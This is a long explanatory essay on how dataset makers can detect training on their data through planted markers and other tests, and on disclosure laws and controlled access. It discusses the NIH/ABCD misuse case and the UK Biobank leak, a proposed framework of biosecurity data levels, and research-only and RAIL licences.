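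Detection is therefore most promising for material that exists only in the dataset, such as questions, labels and explanations. A full-text corpus contains less of this material. The way its maker converted equations or citations might leave recognisable traces, but the maker didn't choose those conversion methods at random, so it would be hard to calculate the odds that a model reproduced the traces by chance.

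### Planting markers

A dataset's maker can plant material in it that exists nowhere else. Directory publishers did this long before AI. In *Feist*, the telephone directory case, Rural had inserted fictitious listings to catch copiers, and four of them appeared in Feist's directory. Rural could prove the copying but still lost because nobody owned the facts.

With language models, a dataset's maker can calculate the odds of a false alarm if it picks each marker at random. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, add a random string of characters to many documents before release, then compare how well a model predicts that string with how well it predicts other random strings. A model that was not trained on the documents would predict the added string better than the others only by chance.

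Suppose the university team had planted 20 markers. For each marker, it would have written a list of 100 random codes, picked one at random to add to some of the dataset's records, and kept the other 99 private. Later, the team would measure the probability a suspect model assigns to every code and note which code in each list has the highest.

If the developer never used the dataset, each of the model's favourites has a 1 in 100 chance of being the planted code. The model may have odd preferences among the codes, but this doesn't matter, because the team drew the codes without reference to them. And since the team made 20 separate draws, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly *k* matches is

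P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* markers out of 20. Suppose that the model picks the planted code in five of the 20 lists. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is the sum of these terms:

| Matches | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ | 0.00000133 |
| 6 | 38,760 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99¹⁴ | 0.00000003 |
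| 7 or more | Remaining terms | Less than 0.000000001 |
| **5 or more** | | **About 0.0000014** |

A model that wasn't trained on the dataset has about a 1.4 in a million chance of matching at least five of the 20 markers, so five matches are strong evidence even though the model missed the other 15. Fewer matches would be much weaker evidence. A model that wasn't trained on the dataset has an 18% chance of at least one match, a 1.7% chance of at least two, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of at least three.

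The calculation is valid only if the team draws the codes at random, keeps the lists secret, and sets the pass mark before testing. If the team tests a thousand models and reports only the one with the most matches, three matches are almost no evidence, though five would still be unusual. The team could leave a dated copy of the lists with a third party before release to help show that it didn't choose the codes afterwards.

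The numbers also hold only if nobody else spreads the codes. If someone reposts the dataset and a developer's crawler collects the copy, the model may pass the test even though the developer never visited the original page. The codes would show that the model's training data included the team's text, but not that the developer had seen, let alone accepted, the team's terms.

### Deduplication, paraphrase and closed models

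The test works only if the model has learned the codes, and a model seldom learns a random string from one appearance. Wei and colleagues looked for strings that already occurred in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect those that appeared at least 90 times. At 100 records per code, the team would have to mark 2,000 of its 50,000 records, or 4%. The codes would clutter the dataset for honest users, and if the documentation mentioned the codes, dishonest users could remove them.

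Deduplication, the routine removal of repeated text from training data, could reduce a hundred copies of a marker to one. *Mosaic Memory* (2024) suggests avoiding this by varying each copy slightly. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87, and deduplication is unlikely to remove such copies.

*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a test that doesn't require repeated text. The dataset's maker uses a language model to reword each item several ways, publishes one version and keeps the rest private. If the suspect model consistently predicts the published versions better than the private ones, its developer probably trained on them. The test worked on benchmarks whose items each appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the training data.

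The test is less likely to work after paraphrasing. If a developer has a language model rewrite the 50,000 answers, the rewrite will probably remove every random code. The test would then find no more matches than chance predicts, and the developer would look innocent. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing, using markers that steer a text towards particular topics. But its estimates of how detectable each type of marker is come from earlier research, so the result still needs to be confirmed on models actually trained on rewritten text.

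The team can't do the calculation above on a closed model, which gives users only its answers, because ranking the codes requires their probabilities. It would need a marker that shows up in the answers themselves. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts and later asks the model about them. These facts also survive data filtering better than random strings do, but they are an awkward choice for scientific data because a student or a model could treat an invented finding as real. An invented workshop name would do less harm than an invented drug interaction.

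*Leave No TRACE* (2025) instead rewrites a dataset so that its wording follows a secret statistical pattern, then looks for that pattern in the answers of a model trained on it. The test gave significant results on four datasets and three families of models, and marking about half of the data was enough. It applies to fine-tuning, the later stage of training when developers tend to use small datasets like the team's. But it works poorly when answers are short or allow little choice of wording, as many scientific answers do.

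All these failures favour the developer. A positive result from a well-run marker test is strong evidence that the model was trained on the dataset, but a negative result may mean only that the developer cleaned the data thoroughly.

### Evidence from the developer

A developer's own records can settle questions that statistical tests leave open, and governments have begun to require some disclosure. In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

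The template requires a provider to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the provider's public data of that type, such as text or images. A general description is enough for smaller datasets. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets would have to name only datasets larger than 300 billion tokens. At roughly 10,000 tokens per paper, all of unarXive 2022 is about 19 billion tokens, and the university team's questions and answers might be 10 million.

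Providers must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. An entry for arxiv.org would not show whether they had used a dataset made from arXiv papers.

Few providers complied at first. An exhaustive search described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement should produce more summaries, but the Commission has said it will not check whether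 a provider used any specific work.

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, requires even less detail. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compared the first statements published under it. OpenAI briefly described broad categories, such as public data and data from partners. Google acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, but none of the three statements was specific enough for a copyright owner to act on.

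Companies have good reason to be vague. A detailed statement could help someone sue them for copyright infringement, while Shen and colleagues put the penalty for breaking the California law at up to $2,500 per violation. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has challenged the law, arguing that it forces companies to disclose trade secrets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later.

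Litigation can open the training data itself to inspection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by book authors, a federal court in California allowed the plaintiffs' side to inspect OpenAI's training data. Shen and colleagues warn that searching for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations. They also cite research in which models produced word-for-word passages that were not in the training data, so neither a failed search nor a recited passage is conclusive. File names, download logs and lists of data sources may be more useful because they can identify the dataset itself.

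The maker normally has to sue to get such records, unless an access agreement gives it a right to audit. A university with a weak contract claim and no copyright may lose the case before it receives any of them.

### Proving a forbidden purpose

Even if the university team overcomes these problems and proves that a company's model learned from the team's dataset, it has not proved a breach of a restriction that allows research. Companies do research too, and a model trained for a published experiment may have the same weights as one trained for sale. The test also gives the same result before and after a student's thesis model becomes a product.

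Shen and colleagues make a similar point about consent, which nobody can establish by querying a model. Querying also cannot show where a copy came from. Anthropic's liability in *Bartz* depended on how it had acquired and kept its books, and testing Claude could not have shown whether a book was purchased or pirated.

Some evidence of purpose is public. If a company charges for a product and the product's model passes the marker test, the commercial use is plain enough. But the company may not have trained on the dataset itself. It may have started from a free model already trained on it, as companies do when they build on all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which was trained partly on S2ORC. The team could check by running the same test on the free model. If the markers show up there too, the company may never have used the dataset directly, and the dispute is then over whether the restriction extends to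 trained models.

When the product isn't public, the team needs evidence of people's plans and decisions, such as emails, budgets, customer contracts and the terms of the company's funding for a university project. These records can also show when a research project became a commercial one.

Many forbidden uses leave no trace in a model that a test could detect. An AI research assistant can look up answers in the team's dataset while it runs, without being trained on it, and the EU template does not require providers to report data used only in this way. An employer can also compare two job candidates by their review scores without using a model.

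## What can controlled access enforce that a public download cannot?

Controlled access lets a dataset's maker choose who gets the data, even if the maker can't detect misuse afterwards. The maker also has users' names and can end their access, whereas the maker of a public download usually has no idea who the users are. In the strictest form of controlled access, users analyse the files on a system the maker controls and never receive them.

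| Form of access | What the maker checks | What the maker can log | Whom the maker can sanction | What stops a copy from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through gate | Usually only that the visitor accepted the terms | An account and contact details | The account holder | Nothing |
| Request form | The identity and purpose that the applicant states | The request and the decision | The applicant | Nothing |
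| Credentialed access | Identity, training and a signed agreement | The application and the signature | The person who signed | Only the user's promise |
| Committee approval | The applicant's post, institution and project | Approved users, projects and reports | The researcher and the institution | Promises and security rules at the institution |
| Secure environment | Much the same as a committee | Logins, analyses and exports | The researcher and the institution | Download blocks and, ideally, a check on every output |

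### From a click to a signature

A click-through gate mainly prevents users from later arguing that they never saw the terms. It does little to establish who they are, but a site can ask for more. To access one gated medical model on Hugging Face, users must share their contact details, accept a licence and link to proof that they have completed a course on research ethics.

A request form, like the one for unarXive 2022, adds a person who can refuse.

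PhysioNet, the medical data repository, checks applicants before they can download its credentialed datasets. Clifford (2026), in *From PhysioNet to Foundation Models*, counts 215 databases there as of June 2025, plus more than 150 that require credentials. According to the instructions for Georgia Tech's *BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon*, applicants submit a training certificate, and students and postdocs also name a supervisor as a reference. Approval may take several business days. Applicants then sign an agreement for the particular dataset and download the files.

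PhysioNet's agreement restricts data to research about as firmly as a contract can. Users promise that they want the data "for the sole purpose of lawful use in scientific research" and will use it for nothing else. They also promise not to share access with anyone, so each colleague has to apply separately. These duties continue after the agreement ends. The wording doesn't exclude companies, so a scientist at a drug manufacturer can also sign it.

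Once researchers download the data, PhysioNet relies on them to protect it. A researcher who pastes a patient's record into a commercial chatbot has sent it to another company, perhaps without thinking of that as sharing. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends running language models locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must make sure that it doesn't retain the data, and PhysioNet advises them to check that it doesn't train on the data or let staff read it. PhysioNet acknowledges that it cannot verify what outside services do.

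### Approval by a committee

Committees of employees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review requests for genetic data. McIntire (2026), in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, a *New York Times* investigation, reports that applicants must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists with their institution's authorisation. They must also describe their planned research, so the NIH approves a particular project rather than research in general.

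The NIH controls access to data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has collected brain scans, test results and DNA from more than 11,000 American children. The misuse of its data began with an application for a different collection. In 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked for data on about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. He said he was studying differences in brain size and cognitive ability between men and women. In an email that came out in a later lawsuit, a collaborator had called this topic "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing the intelligence of races.

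In August 2019 Pesta and three co-authors published a paper on race and intelligence using the Philadelphia data. The next month the NIH ordered him to stop work and began an investigation. About a year later, while still investigating, it approved his request for the ABCD data. In 2021 it suspended his access to its repositories for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever issued. Pesta denies misleading the NIH. His university fired him in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Professor Loses Appeal Over Firing for Racial IQ Gap Article* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court refused to revive his lawsuit over the firing.

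The penalties did not recover the data. Pesta told university investigators that he had destroyed it, but he couldn't say for certain whether a collaborator had copied it from the computer in his home. According to McIntire, members of the group have used the ABCD data in at least 16 papers, which mainstream geneticists reject as biased and unscientific.

The scientists who run the ABCD Study confirm in *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* that Pesta gave the NIH misleading information, used the data for purposes outside his approved application and shared it with an unauthorised person. They object that Pesta himself published no articles using ABCD data. But McIntire attributes the 16 papers to the group, so the two accounts differ less than the objection suggests.

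A research-only restriction alone would have been nearly useless here, because the group could have called its work research. The NIH could act because it had approved a named person for a described project. But it had relied on that person's description, and a committee cannot reject a purpose that the applicant hides. It also cannot control what people conclude from the data. The ABCD scientists acknowledge that "technical safeguards to data access cannot protect against analytic and interpretive misuse".

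Identity checks can also fail. A former NIH official and one of the ABCD study's directors told McIntire that a researcher in China obtained the study's data in 2024 by faking an affiliation with an American university.

Government records that the *Times* reviewed list at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which someone improperly released NIH genetic data, used it for unapproved purposes or left it vulnerable to theft. The NIH approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, or about 1,460 for every known incident. This rate is low, but the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, reported in 2025 that the NIH lacked the resources to monitor all downloads properly and might be missing violations.

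The NIH has since tightened access to ABCD data, and applicants must now complete training and pass a test. ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* adds that they must work at an approved institution and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. The rule about past misuse or misconduct might not have stopped the NIH from approving Pesta's ABCD request, because the NIH had not yet finished investigating him.

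NIH has also tightened security. Since January 2025, users of its genetic data have had to attest that their institution's computers meet a much stricter federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, according to COGR, an association of research universities. NIH also bans access by institutions in "countries of concern", as its notice on repository standards mentions (NIH, 2025). These rules make theft harder, but an approved professor with a misleading proposal could satisfy all of them.

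### Analysis inside a secure environment

In a secure environment, also called a trusted research environment, researchers run their code where the data is held and take away only their results. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, began sending copies of its data to approved researchers in 2012. It opened an online platform of this kind to all of them in 2021, and since 2024 it has required nearly all of them to work there.

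UK Biobank also vets projects and checks researchers' backgrounds. Each institution signs an agreement that limits the data to an approved project and forbids sharing it with others. Institutions report on their compliance every year, and UK Biobank staff compare publications with the approved project. Vetting can keep people out. McIntire cites a *Guardian* report that the British authorities blocked one of Pesta's co-authors because he and his colleagues were "not bona fide researchers".

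On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. A report by its oversight committee, UK Biobank (2026), describes three listings that appeared to offer participants' records without names, one covering all 500,000 people. In two cases, the lead researchers, who worked at hospitals, said that someone not registered on the project had gained access through a registered researcher's account. The third case was still unexplained in June.

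UK Biobank had blocked downloads of its original files but allowed researchers to download their own results, and no system checked whether those results contained participants' records. Researchers could therefore export records without hacking the platform. UK Biobank believes the people involved modified the data and then exported it.

Controlled access helped UK Biobank trace the leaks. It could match the participant codes in a seller's screenshot to the project that had received them, much as a dataset's maker can with planted markers. Within three days of the warning, UK Biobank had written to three Chinese institutions. The method was imperfect, because one screenshot pointed to a hospital in Beijing, but the dataset the hospital got from the seller matched a project in Shanghai.

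Alibaba removed the listings with the help of the British and Chinese governments, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. UK Biobank banned the institutions it held responsible, and Britain's data protection regulator began looking into whether a third party had committed a crime. All of this depended on a tip-off. An independent expert who reviewed the incident noted that UK Biobank's own monitoring had not flagged any of the listings.

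UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone on 23 April. In June it said the platform would stay closed until it had a system for checking outputs, probably a manual one at first. It estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff and planned to have an automated system in 2027. It also accepted eight other recommendations, including a review of how it approves researchers and a dedicated security team.

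The copies UK Biobank sent out before 2024 may be the harder problem. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their data after their agreements ended. Other researchers had accidentally posted participants' records on GitHub along with their code. UK Biobank's agreement gives it the right to audit deletions, and the committee recommended that it start auditing, concentrating on the riskiest cases. The maker of a public dataset has no such right and no list of users to audit.

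### Models trained on controlled data

An access agreement can state in advance whether a restriction on data also covers models trained on it, which ImageNet's users were left to argue about. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes generative models trained on its controlled genetic data, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives". Approved users may develop such a model if the NIH has approved that use, and may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must not keep the model after the project closes, but can ask to renew the project if they need it for longer.

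These rules are interim, and the NIH intends to issue further guidance. It adopted them because a model might reveal its training data. The agency's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked researchers how to prevent such leaks while still allowing innovation.

If the same rule had applied to ImageNet, university laboratories could not have published their trained models under permissive licences, and the field would have lost many useful models.

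PhysioNet's standard agreement has no equally explicit statement about models, although it forbids users to share access to the data. UK Biobank's committee warned that people might be able to prompt a trained model into reproducing participants' records. It called for an expedited review of that risk but did not propose a rule.

### Grading biological data by risk

Most access controls on health data protect the people the data describes. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes using similar methods to keep dangerous abilities out of AI models. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from the data.

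| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on download volume |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware keys and watermarks |
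| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, with links to a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Pre-screening and the closest monitoring |

Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained it further on human-infecting viruses, and it got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. This is close to the comparison that Zhou and colleagues' viral protein benchmark lacked, because it tests the same model before and after the data was added. It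 also shows why leaving data out of a model's training is a weak safeguard if anyone can download the data and train the model on it.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to set the rules for all scientists, including those in companies, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They argue that the rules must be objective, and criticize current American policy for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipated" an experiment would produce. Their own definitions of the four restricted levels use the same phrase, though they accept that the board would have to replace these definitions with lists of particular viruses, data types and quantities.

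They also acknowledge a weakness in the higher levels, which mostly cover laboratory measurements of what viruses do, on the assumption that a model can't work this out from genetic sequences alone. Some models already predict how well viruses will thrive using only sequences. If these models keep improving, restricting the measurements will achieve less, and the levels will need revision.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more cautiously, as support for data controls. Even people who favour such controls have not settled their scope. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at the non-profit NTI, considers it an open question whether the controls should cover only human pathogens or a broader range of biological data.

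Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but a sympathetic blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), objects that this might happen too late. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers were using related data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the proposal, a panel would have had to recognise the emergency while its scale was still unclear, and even a short delay could have slowed vaccines and tests. An exception that started automatically, for example when a new virus began to spread between people, might avoid some of the delay, though somebody would still have to confirm that the virus was spreading.

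### Keeping the data back

Some dataset makers withhold data so that they don't have to supervise how people use it. UK Biobank withholds some details that could identify someone, such as rare occupations and doctors' unedited notes, so approved researchers can't leak them.

Withholding a dataset completely can limit its influence. Clifford compares two early collections of heart recordings. MIT and a Boston hospital distributed theirs widely, and it became a standard for testing medical devices. The American Heart Association never made its collection public, and Clifford thinks it never had quite the same impact. He has spent much of his career supporting PhysioNet, so he isn't neutral, but it's easy to see why people would build on the data they could get.

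PhysioNet's annual competitions let outsiders measure how well their methods perform on data that the organisers never release. Teams train their programs on public data and submit the code, which the organisers run on the withheld test set. Each team gets a limited number of attempts, so it can't work out the answers by trial and error. Nobody can leak the test set or train a model on it without the organisers' help.

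Withholding a dataset protects less when its raw material is public. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets, 70 of which drew on Twitter, now X. The makers of such a dataset can withhold their selection and labels, which would make it harder to train a program that produces abuse, but other people may still be able to find the posts on the platform.

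### What a maker can gate when the papers are public

Controlled access is less effective for datasets built from papers than for medical records, because the papers may be available elsewhere. A company that is refused access to unarXive 2022 can still get the papers from arXiv, whereas nobody can download 500,000 people's medical records from another website.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept a similar limit by applying their framework only to newly created data. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues includes the kind of measurements that the framework would put in its upper levels, but the framework would not cover them because laboratories had already published them. Access controls would have had to begin when the laboratories made the measurements.

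A gate is worth more when it protects something that an outsider would struggle to recreate:

- **Expert labels.** Judgments by specialists are expensive to repeat. Labels from a language model are much less so, because a competitor can run a similar model on the same papers.
- **Unpublished measurements.** If the paper contains only averages or a chart, the maker can still control the detailed results behind them.
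- **Private contributions.** Nobody else could collect the scores that authors gave Yang and colleagues from closed conferences without asking the authors again.
- **Records that have since disappeared.** A person who starts collecting today can't get the overwritten ICLR scores that the same team saved from the official site.
- **Links between records.** A table connecting authors to their scores, jobs and private comments may take months to assemble. Determined people can repeat the work if every source is public, but a gate at least avoids doing it for them.

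The timing of access controls matters as much as what they cover. If a maker puts any of these online for a week before restricting access, other people may already have copies, which was the problem Duke University had with its video footage.

A gate would have had a modest effect for the university team in the invented example. The team's 50,000 questions and answers came from a language model and public papers, so the company could have made its own version without asking. But to get the team's version, the engineer would have had to give a name and sign an agreement. The team would then have had somebody to contact when the product appeared, and a much better contract claim. It could also have kept 5,000 questions private and offered to test other people's models on them.

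### Who pays for the controls

Controlled access makes research harder to check. A reader who doubts a result based on PhysioNet's restricted data can apply for the same data, and the agreement requires researchers who openly publish their results to share their code. The NIH's rule on generative models is a bigger obstacle, because once a project has closed and its researchers have deleted the model, a sceptical reader has to get approval and train a new one, which may not behave quite the same way.

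Controlled access can also shut out researchers who have done nothing wrong. When UK Biobank closed its platform because of other people's breaches, it emailed 28,582 researchers and stopped analyses that were still running. Some wrote back about thesis deadlines and funded projects. An honest scientist at an institution in a country of concern can't get the NIH's controlled data.

Controlled access is hardest on people outside rich institutions. The NIH's rules on who may apply exclude most independent researchers. A large university can spread the expense of a compliant computer system over hundreds of projects, while a small college might need it for one. NIH (2025) sought comment on a draft policy that would set common rules for data about research participants. In response, AMIA (2026), a medical informatics association, warned that prescriptive security standards would burden institutions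 with few resources.

A shared secure environment could reduce this disadvantage by sparing researchers from building their own. The ABCD Study's *Data Sharing* page promises one for investigators whose institutions do not plan to meet the federal standard, but a security review delayed it from spring to autumn 2026. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for such a platform, with user fees helping to support its operation. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which covers models rather than datasets, similarly asks funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access responsibly.

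Slow decisions can do as much damage as high fees. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, NIH committees can take months to decide on a request, scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals, and appeals are difficult or impossible. A doctoral student with a year of funding left may choose another topic rather than wait.

Few makers of paper-derived datasets could afford a committee or a secure environment, and for most of their data neither would be worth the expense. A request form is easy to set up, but somebody has to answer the requests for as long as people want the data. If that person leaves the university and nobody takes over, even applicants with a good reason will get no reply.

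## Are restrictions worth stating if they are weakly enforced?

Most makers of paper-derived datasets lack the resources to check what users do, so they have to decide whether to state a restriction they will probably never enforce. Stating it takes one sentence, and most of the burden beyond that falls on the people who read and obey it.

### Reasons to state a restriction

Some users want to know what the maker would object to. IBM could leave MS MARCO out of its training data only because Microsoft had stated that the dataset was for research. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that a dataset's creators are well placed to understand its appropriate uses, and that a licence lets them pass on what they know. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* calls disclaimers important even though makers can't enforce them on their own.

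A written restriction also gives people inside institutions the basis they need to act against a forbidden use without winning a lawsuit. A company's lawyer can veto a dataset without predicting how a court would rule on preemption. A university can discipline a researcher, a journal editor can ask an author to explain a forbidden use, and a hosting site can remove a copy whose uploader has stripped out the terms. But the restriction won't always decide whether a dataset gets used. Practitioners told Mahari and colleagues that they also consider where a dataset came from, who made it and whether other developers already use it, so a popular dataset may seem safe whatever its terms.

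Timing also favours stating a restriction, because a maker can relax one whenever it likes but can seldom take back a permission. In April 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) moved Dolma, a training corpus that includes academic papers, to a permissive licence, and needed only to publish a short notice, *Making a switch* (2024). The university team in the invented example couldn't do the reverse, because anyone who has its files under CC BY may go on using them commercially. A maker that is unsure what to allow therefore has good reason to start strict. If somebody then uses the data in an objectionable way, the maker can at least show that it never authorised the use.

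Restrictions may also change what researchers regard as normal. The creators of Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which ban particular harmful uses, hoped for this, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* There is little evidence that it worked. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, found that many AI licences ban similar things, sometimes in almost identical words. This is good evidence that developers copy each other's licences, but it doesn't show that anyone behaves differently.

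### Reasons to leave it out

An unenforced restriction can make a risky release look safe. A reviewer who reads "for research purposes only" may stop asking whether the files should be public, and people whose private remarks are in the dataset may think somebody is protecting them. The lawyer Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, similarly wondered how much of the point of one RAIL licence was "expressing ethical concern as opposed to really going after unethical uses", since its drafters could have done more in the terms.

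Restrictions also hinder the research they are supposed to permit. People used Dolma to train multilingual models, test cheaper training methods and guess what data closed models had learned from. AI2 had not expected these uses and decided that they needed a more flexible licence. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) describes more ordinary obstacles, such as registration forms required without justification and separate usage agreements that add terms to the licence. These may be lawful, but they make it harder to reuse data and repeat experiments.

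Stating restrictions can also let people with a close connection to the data decide the terms of its use. *Terms of Care* (2026) offers disability communities a fill-in licence for their own datasets, with boxes for banning uses such as surveillance and pornography and a space to add others. Chandrasekhar, in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, describes a University of Pretoria licence for African-language datasets that requires users in rich countries to offer something in return, such as money or a partnership.

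A team that compiles other people's papers has a much weaker claim to set such restrictions. Adding "research only" to a CC BY paper in practice withdraws permission that the author gave, and CC BY forbids people who share the material from adding terms that limit what recipients may do with it. A research-only restriction on paragraphs copied from CC BY papers may therefore breach the papers' licences.

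Whether a weakly enforced restriction is worth stating depends largely on who would cause the harm. If a dataset's maker worries about misuse by hiring committees, which have lawyers and care about their reputations, a clear restriction might persuade many of them to comply, and each candidate spared is a gain even if other committees ignore it. If the maker worries that one determined person will misuse data on viruses, everyone else's compliance won't prevent that, so the maker should consider withholding the data.

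### What careful developers give up

Mahari and colleagues' audit gives some idea of how much data developers would give up by obeying restrictions. They traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections. Of these datasets, 46.1% allowed commercial use, 23.3% had non-commercial or academic-only terms, and the team found no licence for the rest.

| Measure | Commercial use allowed | Non-commercial or academic only |
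|---|---|---|
| Average number of tasks | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Average number of sources | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Average number of topics | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Average number of languages | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Share of datasets written by a model | 12.8% | 45.5% |

The restricted datasets were more varied, except in languages. A company that obeyed every restriction would have plenty of data for translation and classification but lose much of the data for explanation, logic and creative writing. In 2023, 61% of new datasets had restrictive terms, up from about 20% in earlier years.

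Part of the gap comes from OpenAI's contract rather than from academics who wrote "research only". Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's ban on developing competing models as a non-commercial licence, and nearly half of the restricted datasets came from language models, which tend to produce longer and more varied text. The average number of sources also has a wide margin of error, and only 2.8% of the datasets drew on academic papers.

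Training on less varied data doesn't always make a model worse. Mahari and colleagues cite an experiment in which avoiding copyrighted and heavily restricted text hurt performance, but IBM's search models matched their rivals without training on MS MARCO. The effect probably depends on whether the excluded data has a good substitute, as a full-text corpus from arXiv usually does.

Cautious developers also avoid datasets with no licence, because they can't tell whether the maker left it out on purpose. So a maker who doesn't mind commercial use should say so.

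### Separate permissions for data and models

Some of the drawbacks of restrictions come from vague wording, which a dataset's maker can fix. Benjamin and colleagues designed the Montreal Data License to fix this problem. It lets the maker choose from a menu of permissions, some covering the data itself, such as the right to add labels or pass on copies, and others covering models trained on it.

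| Permission | What the user may do with a trained model |
|---|---|
| Research | Study it and build on it, under the same limits |
| Publish | Also release it, for others to use in research or publication only |
| Internal use | Use its output for any purpose inside the organisation |
| Output commercialization | Sell its answers or predictions, but not the model |
| Model commercialization | Sell the model or build it into a product |

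Under the "Publish" permission, a student who later founds a company can release a thesis model but needs another permission to sell it, whatever the student originally planned. The permission explicitly restricts the trained model, which would have settled the question that ImageNet's users raised in discussion forums. It also doesn't depend on who employs the researcher, so a company's scientists can publish on the same terms as a professor.

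Benjamin and colleagues suggest that a data provider could let companies experiment under the "Research" permission, then negotiate a fee if they want to sell the result. A university that did this would have a price list, so it could more easily prove a loss than one that gives everything away.

The Montreal licence can't create rights that a dataset's maker lacks. Benjamin and colleagues treat its permissions as contract terms, so someone who finds a stray copy hasn't agreed to them, and they acknowledge that clear terms don't help if the maker had no right to collect the data. The licence also seems to have remained niche, since Chandrasekhar still lists it among emerging licences although it dates from 2019. Unfamiliar terms take time to read, and Mahari and colleagues found that custom licences already made up 9.6% of those in their audit. A maker might do better to borrow the Montreal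 definitions for a short agreement than to expect users to know the licence by name.

### Banning harms instead of commerce

The other weakness of "research only" is that it allows or excludes people regardless of whether their use is harmful. RAIL licences address this by banning particular uses. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven such licences into 22 bans. Nearly all the licences forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. OpenRAIL licences allow commercial use, as long as users pass the bans on to anyone they share the material with.

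For a dataset of review scores, a ban on judging individual researchers would address the maker's fear much better than a research-only restriction. It would prohibit anyone, including academics, from using the scores to rank named students, but would allow a company to use them to build a search tool.

Developers have adopted these licences mostly for models. In January 2024, 41,700 model repositories on Hugging Face had a RAIL licence, or 24.0% of those with any licence. By 2025 the share had fallen to 12.1%, against 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. But almost 650,000 models had licences by then, so 12.1% is about 79,000, nearly twice the earlier number. The two studies may not have counted the same licences, but the use of RAIL seems to have kept growing, though more slowly than the use of other licences.

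McDuff and colleagues also ran a website that generates custom RAIL licences. People made 308 licences in 14 months, and they most often chose the version that adds a research-only limit. Many makers wanted this broader restriction even though the tool already let them ban specific harms.

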